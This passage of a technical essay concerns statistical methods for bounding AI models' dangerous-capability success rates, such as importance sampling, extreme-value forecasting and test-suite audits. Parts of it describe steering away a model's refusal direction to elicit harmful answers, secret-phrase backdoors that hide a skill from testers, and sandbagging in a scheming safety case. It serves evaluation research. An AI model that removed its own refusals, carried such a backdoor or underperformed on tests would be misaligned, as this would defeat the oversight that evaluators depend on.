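| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |

The milestone method would have put the model's success rate on the programming task below a 1% threshold, though the model solved the task in 3 of 100 runs. The estimate also depended heavily on the starting point for the second milestone. Starting from the model's own work gave 0.1%, and starting from a human solution gave 4.3%.

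The last column shows DeepMind's method for milestones that a model never passed, expert best-of-N. At every step, the model proposes N continuations, and the evaluators sort them by how probable the model considers each one. A human expert then chooses the first that would make progress. If that is number i on the list, the step counts as having a probability of

1 / (i × (i + 1)),

and the estimate for the task is the product over all the steps.

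Each step halves the estimate, even when the expert accepts the first suggestion every time. A task with eight trivial steps can therefore score no higher than 1/256, or 0.4%. The doubling task got this score although the model nearly always solved it. All four tasks in the table would pass at a 1% threshold. Adding trivial steps lowers the score without making a task any harder, so no formula can convert these scores into success rates.

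The researchers who ran the tests proposed instead multiplying the shares of continuations that make progress. This raised the estimate for the doubling task to 98%, but the estimate for the freon task was still only 24%. The method also assumes that a run never recovers from a bad step. The researchers concluded that only complete runs could reliably bound a model's success rate on realistic tasks. DeepMind's last resort, the probability the model assigns to a human-written solution, gives a lower bound because it counts only one of many possible solutions.

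### Estimating very small rates directly

An ordinary test needs about 30,000 failures to support a bound of 0.01% on a success rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They estimate probabilities of about 0.01% from 500 samples.

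Their method is importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers far more often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x) and the copy gives it with probability q(x), the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × [h(x_1) × p(x_1)/q(x_1) + ... + h(x_k) × p(x_k)/q(x_k)],

where h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose harmful answers make up 20% of the copy's output, and each is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original. Of 500 samples, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate will be 0.01%. Direct sampling would usually have found nothing.

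Angell and colleagues make the copy with activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it runs. They take the difference between the average activity on harmful and harmless prompts as the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove that direction. Removing too much makes the copy's answers so unlike the original's that the weights vary wildly. They limit this variation by mixing the copy's predictions with the original's, or by switching to the original after the first part of an answer. They tune these settings on a tenth of the queries.

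The method was tested on five small open models and 313 harmful queries. Many queries produced harmful answers, but only rarely. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it gave a single answer to each without random sampling, but 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples per query. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Importance sampling generally gave estimates that agreed with those from the 10,000 samples, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

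The comparison left out queries for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, since there was no rate to compare with. Those queries are the most similar to the cases an inability claim covers. For one query, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

### Why a low estimate is not an upper bound

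Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far too low without any sign of a problem. Suppose the original model succeeds in 0.1% of samples. Half of those successes use a method that the altered copy uses often, and the other half use a method that the copy uses once in 100,000 samples. If we draw 500 samples from the copy, there is a 99.5% chance that the second method never appears. The estimate will then be about 0.05%, half the true rate. The average is correct only because the other 0.5% of estimates are far too high.

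A developer could protect against this by taking half the samples from the original model, so that no answer has a weight above 2. But successes that the copy never produces can then appear only in that half. With no successes in 500 samples, the guaranteed upper bound would be 1.2%, compared with 0.6% for 500 ordinary attempts. Without an assumption about how the copy succeeds, importance sampling makes the upper bound worse.

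The method is also harder to apply to inability claims. Removing a model's tendency to refuse makes harmful answers more common because the model could already write them. An inability claim has to hold with safeguards removed, so its test should start from something like the altered copy. To make successes at a hard task more common, the developer would need a more skilled copy, perhaps one given hints or extra training, that still succeeded in the same ways as the original. The importance weights are also products over every token, so they could become extremely uneven in a run that lasts for hours. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models without extended reasoning, though they describe how to extend the method. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and depends on an automated judge.

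Even an accurate estimate covers only one wording of a query. When Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each query, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's rate went from 0.02% to 45%.

High estimates are more useful than low ones, because direct sampling can confirm them. Angell and colleagues took the paraphrase with the highest estimate for each of 100 queries and drew 100 ordinary samples from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these paraphrases, compared with 11% of the original queries. A developer could use such estimates to choose which tasks and prompts to try first, while still basing the bound on failures in ordinary sampling.

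## What can be said of tasks that were never tested

The 14,950 failures in the running example come from 50 tasks. A model that solved a fifty-first task on every attempt would have produced the same results, so the failures alone put no limit on its success rate at that task. The bound Colombi and colleagues give for unsolved tasks doesn't help either, because it covers only tasks the developer attempted. To draw any conclusion about untested tasks, the developer needs an assumption that connects them to the tested ones.

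CAISI draws a related distinction in NIST AI 800-3, a document on statistical models for AI evaluations. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently. For the highest success rate, the direction of the error is also known, because the highest rate among the tested tasks can't exceed the highest among all tasks.

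### Drawing tasks at random

Suppose the developer has a list of 1,000 tasks, of which a share w is within reach, and draws K of them at random. If testing could show for certain whether each drawn task was within reach, the chance of finding none would be about

(1 - w)^K.

If a model's success rate is below the threshold on all of 59 tasks drawn at random, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it reaches the threshold on fewer than 5% of such tasks, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%. This is the same formula as for a run of failures at one task, with tasks in place of attempts. Among 1,000 tasks, the model could still reach the threshold on as many as 49.

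The developer never draws the same task twice, so the exact chance comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which lowers the 49 only to 48 in this example. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* uses the same distribution to calculate how likely testing some of the animals in a shipment is to detect an infection. The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks the developer would have to draw, and find below the threshold, to make stronger claims with 95% confidence.

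| Claim about the 1,000 tasks | Tasks to draw |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 are within reach | 57 |
| Fewer than 10 are within reach | 258 |
| Fewer than 5 are within reach | 450 |
| At most one is within reach | 777 |
| None is within reach | 950 |

The figure in the last row is so high because a random sample of 950 tasks has a one in twenty chance of missing any particular task. Random sampling can therefore put an upper bound on the share of solvable tasks with few tests, but it saves almost no testing when a single solvable task is enough for an attacker. Veterinary researchers reach the same conclusion about herds. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, absolute proof that a population is free from an infection would require testing every individual with a test that never errs.

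The developer doesn't have to choose a threshold to use this method. If the success rates on 59 randomly drawn tasks were known, the highest would, with 95% confidence, be at least as high as the rates on 95% of the tasks on the list. Statisticians call such a value a tolerance limit, and Wilks worked out the theory in 1941. A table in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) gives this sample size of 59, and 299 for covering 99% with the same confidence.

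If the developer wants to allow one drawn task above the limit, the number of tasks required rises from 59 to 93. A developer who draws 80 tasks still cannot allow an exception, even though 59 would have been enough to allow none. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises Wilks's method for this kind of waste, which often makes its limits more extreme than necessary.

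Values can exceed a tolerance limit, though it is easy to mistake for a maximum. In a simulation, *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) drew 59 values, took the highest, about 45, as the limit, and then drew 1,000 more samples of 59. Almost a quarter of the new samples (234) contained a higher value, even though these figures imply that the limit covered about 99.5% of the population, well above the intended 95%.

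### Dividing the error between tasks and attempts

The developer can't tell for certain whether the model can solve a sampled task, because the evidence consists of failed attempts. The developer can therefore make a false claim in two ways. The sample may contain no solvable task although many exist, or it may contain one that the model happened to fail on every attempt. The combined probability of these two errors must not exceed alpha.

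The simplest solution is to give each error half of alpha. If 5% of tasks are solvable, the developer has to draw 72 tasks to keep the chance of drawing no solvable task to 2.5%. Each drawn task needs 368 attempts to keep the chance that the model fails every attempt at a solvable task to 2.5%, for a total of 26,496 attempts. As with the all-tasks claim, the second error needs no correction for the number of tasks.

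An exact calculation needs fewer attempts. A drawn task exposes the problem only if it is within reach and the model succeeds at it at least once. For a task right at the threshold, the chance of at least one success is 1 - (1 - p0)^n, so the chance that all K drawn tasks pass is

[1 - w × (1 - (1 - p0)^n)]^K,

provided that the results on different tasks are independent. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* uses a formula of this kind for disease surveys, where the chance that a test detects an infected animal takes the place of the chance of at least one success. With 299 attempts per task, testing 59 tasks leaves a 5.7% chance of a false claim, slightly too high, and 62 tasks are enough. The table shows other ways to support the claim that fewer than 5% of tasks are within reach at a 1% threshold.

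| Attempts per task | Tasks to draw | Attempts in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,990 | 5,990 |
| 59 | 133 | 7,847 |
| 100 | 94 | 9,400 |
| 299 | 62 | 18,538 |
| 688 | 59 | 40,592 |

The total number of attempts is lowest when every attempt is at a newly drawn task. But the developer then needs a very long list of tasks, and each new one costs money to write. The result also bounds only the average success rate. If 5% of tasks had a success rate of 1%, the average would be at least 0.05%, and 5,990 failures are just enough to rule that out. With more attempts per task, the developer also gets a useful bound for each task drawn.

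If the developer had picked the 50 tasks of the running example at random from a long list, the 14,950 failures would support both the all-tasks claim about those 50 and the claim that fewer than about 6.1% of the tasks on the list are within the model's reach.

Tasks that come in groups weaken the second claim. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that animals from the same herd tend to resemble each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten from different herds. The usual remedy is to multiply the sample size by a design effect,

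1 + (b - 1) × ρ,

where b is the number of animals from each herd and ρ measures how alike they are. If a developer draws pieces of software at random and writes five tasks for each, with a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the 59 tasks become 107. The formula was made for estimating averages, so here it is only a rough guide.

### Attackers who choose their tasks

Few suites of dangerous tasks are random samples, because evaluators write tasks that they can build and grade, and nobody has a complete list to draw from. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that results on a test set support statistical predictions about other questions from the same set, but add that the tasks people face in the real world don't come from such sets.

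Even a genuine random sample would provide little information about how often an attacker who chooses the task would succeed. Suppose the model always solves 48 of the 1,000 tasks and never solves the rest, which the sample of 59 can't rule out. An attacker who picks tasks blindly would need about 15 tries for an even chance of success, but one who knows which tasks the model can solve would succeed on the first try. The attacker could also think of a task that isn't on the list, for which the sample provides no evidence.

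The developer can test more heavily the tasks that the model is most likely to be able to do. Stevenson lists formulas for this kind of risk-based sampling in disease surveys, which need an estimate of how much more common the disease is in some groups than in others. Suppose the model is five times as likely to be able to do a task in one fifth of the list as a task in the rest. If the developer draws only from that fifth and the model fails every task, 21 tasks instead of 59 are enough to show with 95% confidence that the model can do fewer than 5% of the whole list. If the estimate is wrong and the model is equally likely to be able to do tasks in both groups, the same 21 failures give only 66% confidence.

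### Forecasting the highest rate

A random sample bounds how many tasks have success rates above a threshold, but not how high the highest success rate might be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast that highest rate by extrapolation. They address chatbots that answer billions of queries after release but only hundreds or thousands in testing. For each query, they define the elicitation probability as the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. A query here corresponds to a task, and its elicitation probability to the task's success rate.

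They forecast three measures of risk, each of which has a counterpart in an inability claim:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries. It corresponds to the maximum rate.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold. It corresponds to the share of tasks within reach.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers every query once. It corresponds to the chance of any success in one round of attempts at all the tasks.

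The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of a great many values follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the one called the Gumbel distribution, after converting each elicitation probability p to a score of

-ln(-ln p).

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, so that one in a million and one in a thousand are clearly apart. If the Gumbel assumption is right, then among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. The Gumbel-tail method uses that line as follows:

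1. Measure the elicitation probability of each evaluation query and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters after release, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

For example, suppose the line puts one query in 100 above a probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 above one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies -ln p by 0.83. The forecast for the worst query is 0.007% among 10,000 queries, 0.13% among a million and just under 1% among a hundred million. So even if no query in the evaluation came near a 1% threshold, the developer would expect the worst of a hundred million queries to be at about 1%.

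### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries about each. They then measured the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models would respond to a query with one particular harmful sentence. Computing this chance takes a single pass through the network. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

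The Gumbel-tail forecasts missed the true worst-query risk by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so the remaining misses must have been very large. Accuracy improved with the size of the evaluation set.

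| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for worst-query risk, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Average error for aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row matters most for a safety claim. A valid 95% upper bound is too low at most 5% of the time, but these forecasts were too low about a third of the time. They are useful estimates of where the maximum probably lies, but a developer can't use one as an upper bound. Jones and colleagues mention adding uncertainty estimates as a possible improvement.

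A smaller experiment is closer to an inability test, because it measured probabilities by counting useful answers. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, and 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced a useful answer. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

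In all these experiments, the evaluation queries and the later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model, and they considered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation set contained.

### Rare kinds of task

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the forecasts were much less accurate. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast Qwen3-0.6B's highest chance of such a response across 2,050 other prompts, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

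They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the points used to fit it and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of task that will produce the highest scores. Random sampling doesn't guarantee the second. In one of their tests, an agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. A sample of 96 layouts usually contained none of these, while a set of 1,920 almost always contained at least one. The line fitted to the 96 described only how the agent behaved on ordinary layouts.

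A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability can be false because the model succeeds at a kind of task the tests left out. A suite of 50 hacking tasks might contain none that depend on a particular obscure file format, and the model may know that format well. No forecasting formula can predict the model's success on such tasks from its other scores if scores on common tasks carry little information about scores on rare ones.

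Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that forecasts from small samples become accurate. In the grid task, this cut the squared error by a factor of 14. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. Another problem for inability claims is that an attacker who can fine-tune the model may undo the training.

### Forecasts for reworded queries

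Angell and colleagues made a more modest kind of forecast with their estimates of rare harmful answers. If F(t) is the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability of t or less, the chance that at least one of D new queries exceeds t is

1 - F(t)^D.

If one evaluation query in 1,000 is above 10%, for instance, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will be. Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 7,725 paraphrases, 25 for each of 309 harmful queries. They used a random 30% for evaluation and treated the other 70% as unseen, and the predictions were close to the actual results. Their estimates measure the chance of any answer that a judge considers harmful, which is closer to the real concern than the chance that the model produces one fixed sentence.

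But this was an easy test. Paraphrases of the same query fell into both groups, so the unseen queries were new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. With a random split, the chance that even one of the 309 queries had no paraphrase in that set is only about 4%. The unseen group was also little more than twice the size of the evaluation group. And because the formula uses only the observed shares, it assigns zero probability to any result above the highest one in the evaluation.

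### From queries to long agent tasks

The Gumbel-tail method is not specific to chatbots. It needs a random sample of tasks and a score for each that measures how close the model came to success. The grid experiment showed that it is possible to get both for a simple agent, but they are much harder to get for long agent tasks.

The biggest difficulty is calculating the score. Jones and colleagues could calculate a probability of one in a billion from a single pass through the model because they had fixed the sentence in advance. An agent can break into a computer network in countless ways, so its success rate has to be estimated from repeated runs. If every run fails, the observed rate is zero and the score is undefined. In the running example, 14,950 failures would leave no points to fit a line to. Partial progress could serve as a substitute, but milestone scores have produced estimates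 well below a 1% threshold for tasks that a model could do.

Agent evaluations also have too few tasks. The ten best results out of 1,000 queries are the top 1%, but the ten best out of 50 tasks are the top 20%, which is much weaker evidence about the extremes. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would cost $381,000 at $3.81 a run, the price of Irregular's cryptographic challenge, and $30 million at $300 a run.

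The queries in each experiment were also much more alike than agent tasks are. One model generated them all from a single instruction, and they all asked about the same substance. Different hacking tasks need different skills, so there is less reason to expect their success rates to follow a single smooth curve.

The method is best suited to a different question, how much a better prompt could help at one task. A developer could draw a few hundred prompts or tool set-ups from a stated source, measure the success rate with each, and forecast the highest success rate among the 100,000 that attackers might try. This requires a task at which the model sometimes succeeds, so the forecast can indicate that such a task is closer to the threshold than it seems, but it can't show that a task the model always fails would stay below the threshold.

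### Exceptions that no feasible test would find

Besides finite families of environments, Wu and colleagues studied capabilities defined by a rule, such as adding any two numbers of a given length. Each of these capabilities covers so many tasks that an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction. They count the tasks that an otherwise correct model fails, but the same mathematics applies to the case described here, where an otherwise incapable model can solve some tasks.

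Suppose each task is a string of L bits, so that there are 2^L tasks, and the model is a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The evaluator can choose T tasks, using earlier results to pick later ones, and has to estimate how many of the 2^L tasks the model can solve, to within M. Wu and colleagues prove that if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^L / 4,

every method of testing will be wrong more than a third of the time for at least one small circuit.

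The proof compares a model that can solve no tasks with one that can solve a block of 2M + 1 neighbouring tasks at a random position. The evaluator's T attempts have at most a one-in-four chance of including a task from the block. If they miss it, both models fail every attempt, and no estimate of the number of solvable tasks can be within M of both zero and 2M + 1. Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help, because the second model can also be a small circuit that only checks whether a task's number lies between two limits.

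With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion tasks. Even 270 million attempts would not reliably distinguish a model that can solve none of them from one that can solve 1,001.

This is a worst case, and it limits claims about the number of solvable tasks rather than their share. Those 1,001 tasks make up only about one in a billion. Three million failures on randomly drawn tasks would show that the model always succeeds on fewer than one in a million such tasks, whatever its structure. This bound is reassuring only if attackers don't know which tasks are the exceptions.

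How much the worst case matters depends on whether a real model would have such isolated abilities. Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example of a structure that prevents them. A parity function checks whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random inputs would miss the difference only about once in a million times. A model that has learned a general method for a type of task is closer to this example than to the worst case, because the method will usually work on many similar tasks, and a modest sample is likely to include one.

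Models can have isolated abilities too. They may have memorised a published solution to one task, or they may find it online, as GPT-5 did in some of the Cybench tasks that CAISI reviewed. Someone with access to the training could also deliberately teach a model to show a dangerous skill only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Such a backdoor closely resembles the hidden block in the proof, and testing from outside would almost certainly miss it. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks, though they have proved theirs only for circuits. The best protection against a backdoor is to control and inspect the training, which provides a different kind of evidence from failed attempts at tasks.

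### Whether tests can set any upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, even for the tasks tested, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have brought out everything a model can do. Goemans and colleagues call this problem prosaic underelicitation.

In the first results from CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. More attempts with the original tools would only have measured the original rate more precisely.

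*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is well known that tests give only a lower bound on capability. It adds that evaluators, like any agent, have to treat two inputs alike if they cannot tell them apart. In an inability test, an evaluator who sees two tasks as the same will probably test only one of them, even if the model can solve only the other.

These arguments defeat the claim that a model cannot do something under any circumstances, but not a claim that specifies its tasks and set-up. An example of the second kind is that the model's success rate was below 1% on each of 50 named tasks, with a given scaffolding, set of tools and amount of fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a capability claim that omits how evaluators elicited the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. Describing the configuration fixes this, because readers can then judge whether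 an attacker is likely to have a better one.

A conditional bound of this kind is still informative. It rules out luck as the explanation for the failures, which a handful of attempts can't do. Critics can see what they would have to change to prove the developer wrong, and the developer knows which tests to repeat when better scaffolding appears. The bound also applies to attackers whose tools are no better than the evaluators'.

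Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could in principle assess whether people can misuse a current model, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators have an advantage when they can fine-tune the model or remove its safety training and attackers can't, but they lose it if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out what models can do.

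The 95% confidence therefore accounts only for chance variation in the attempts. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that some attacker has much better scaffolding than the evaluators. Increasing the attempts per task from 299 to 459 would lower alpha from 5% to 1%, but it would not reduce that one-in-five chance. The money would be better spent on improving the evaluators' scaffolding.

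The objection has more force when the danger comes from the model acting on its own, because the model may be able to draw more capability out of itself than any human evaluator can. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a claim of this type, that a model lacks the situational awareness and stealth it would need to scheme against its developers. In a counter-case against using evaluations to support this claim, the reviewers argued that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, they also argued that tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot on their own give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment requires.

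## What published evaluations establish about their most solvable task

A reader can calculate a bound on the maximum rate only if the evaluators publish how many attempts the model made at each task and how many succeeded. Developers rarely publish these counts. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents, from GPT-4's technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of harmful results and trials.

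Even an exact count may not bound the success rate on the most solvable task. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that, on four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% upper bound on the share of such prompts is therefore 2.8%. But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Even if all five responses to each of the other 324 prompts were harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful responses to any one of them is 45%. On one of the four flagged prompts, about half of the responses were bad. The bound for that prompt is 81% if two of the five were bad and 92% if three were. Someone who wanted a harmful answer would use that prompt, and the 2.8% figure does not measure how often it would work.

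### Four results recalculated

Some evaluations from 2026 give enough detail for the calculation, including three described earlier: one run of Mythos Preview on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, three trials on each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, and ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

The fourth is Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than the 32-step network, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the latter's twelfth run.

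The table gives 95% upper bounds. The ExploitBench row is for a level of control that a model never reached on any of the flaws.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Attempts per task | Successes | Average rate | A task never solved | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, open-source software | About 7,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.24% | 95% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, level never reached | 41 | 3 | 0 | 2.4% | 63% | 63% |
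| Mythos Preview, 32-step attack | 1 | 10 | 3 | 61% | – | 61% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 1 | 12 | 12 | 100% | – | 100% |

None of the bounds on the highest success rate is close to 1%. The 7,000 runs on open-source software are more than 20 times the number needed to bound a single task's success rate at 1%, but each entry point had only one run. A model that would succeed at a given entry point 95% of the time could still have failed in the only run there. Lowering the ExploitBench bound from 63% to 1% would take 12,259 failed runs instead of 123.

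The evaluators wanted to find out what the models could do, and a few attempts were enough for that.

### One success in N attempts

Evaluators often count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in N attempts. ExploitBench's best-of-three scoring is similar. A task with success rate p counts as solved with probability

1 - (1 - p)^N.

| Success rate | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 299 |
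|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With ten attempts, the rule misses a task with a 5% success rate 60% of the time. If all 50 tasks in the running example had that rate, about 20 of them would count as solved, and the developer would know that the model was dangerous. But if only one task had that rate and the others were impossible for the model, the developer would report 60% of the time that the model had solved none of the 50 tasks. The 500 failures would bound the average success rate at 0.6% and the maximum at 26%.

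The rule is still better than a single attempt per task, and it roughly indicates what an attacker with N attempts could achieve. This indication is reliable for tasks the model solves and much less reliable for the others. If all N attempts at a task fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is still high enough that an attacker making N new attempts could have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, whatever N is.

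Reporting only whether the model solved a task also discards useful information. One success in ten attempts gives an upper bound of 39% on the success rate, while ten in ten give a lower bound of 74%, but both tasks count as solved. Evaluators already have the counts, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

### Results that end an inability claim

Showing that a model has a capability takes far fewer attempts than showing that it lacks one, so even a small test can refute a claim of inability. If a model's success rate on a task chosen in advance were below 1%, it would have less than a 1% chance of solving the task on the only attempt. One success in 12 attempts is weaker evidence of a higher rate, because a model with a 1% success rate would succeed at least once 11% of the time, but two successes in 12 are enough.

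Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the 32-step attack, so its success rate is at least 8.7%, with 95% confidence. On Zero Energy, the corresponding lower bound is 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded 12 times, and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would reduce its lower bound to 66%.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution about the Zero Energy result. The evaluators had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, the simulation had no security team, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is correct for testing an inability claim. Without a security team, the result doesn't show what would happen on a network with active defenders. The head start probably raised the success rate, though only a rerun without the error could show by how much.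 It would have to explain nearly all of the successes for the true rate to be below 1%.

Twelve failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would leave an upper bound of 22% on its success rate, which is too high to support a claim that it can't break into such a network. The newer models' successes make its failures more informative by showing that the network is solvable and that the test setup works. Kaur recommends this kind of check, called a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Developers routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure detects the capability in them.

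With a positive control, it also takes few attempts to show that one model is less capable than another. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 78% success rate, it would fail twice in a row less than 5% of the time, so two failures in two attempts are enough to show that its success rate is below 78%, the lower bound for GPT-6.2 Astra. Showing that its success rate is below 1% would still take 299 failures in a row.

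The ten successes in open-source software show, with 95% confidence, that another sweep of the same software would produce at least five successes on average, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which program they break into. They don't prove that any one entry point has a success rate of 1% or more, since 7,000 entry points with a rate of 0.14% each would also produce about ten successes.

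### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur asks how much a test without any harmful outputs should change someone's mind. Suppose that a model's rate of harmful outputs is either u, which is unacceptable, or a lower and acceptable rate v. If n independent trials produce no harmful output, the odds of u against v are multiplied by

[(1 - u) / (1 - v)]^n.

A test's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one of its results could shift these odds within a fixed testing budget. Kaur calculates it separately for evidence of safety and evidence of danger. The strongest possible evidence of safety is a run with no harmful outputs, so the formula gives that ceiling when n is as large as the budget allows. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise it.

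For example, 520 trials with no successes reduce the odds of a 1% success rate versus a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but reduce the odds of a 0.01% rate versus a 0.005% rate by only about 3%.

Kaur audited eight widely used suites of safety tests. The largest was a 2,100-item subset of SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. AdvBench, one of the most cited suites, has 520 prompts. The table shows how likely a model with a given rate of harmful outputs is to pass without producing any.

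| Rate of harmful outputs | Trials needed for a 5% chance | Chance with 520 trials | Chance with 2,100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% | 81% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | 98% |

Seven of the eight suites have enough items to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. To rule out a harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, the largest suite would need about 140 times as many items, and AdvBench nearly 600 times as many. Kaur concludes that the suites are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If a category of harm is too rare for any feasible test to detect, developers should stop enlarging the tests and rely on other evidence.

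Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that if a new model cut the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%, the suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A suite large enough to show that a model's rate is below 1% can therefore still be too small to show that the model has improved.

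These figures depend on sample size and assumed harm rates, so they do not rank the suites. The suites also measure different things, and one of them, XSTest, tests whether models refuse harmless requests. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although many are variations on the same template. If the prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, AdvBench's 520 prompts would by this rough adjustment be equivalent to only about 274 independent ones, too few to rule out a 1% rate.

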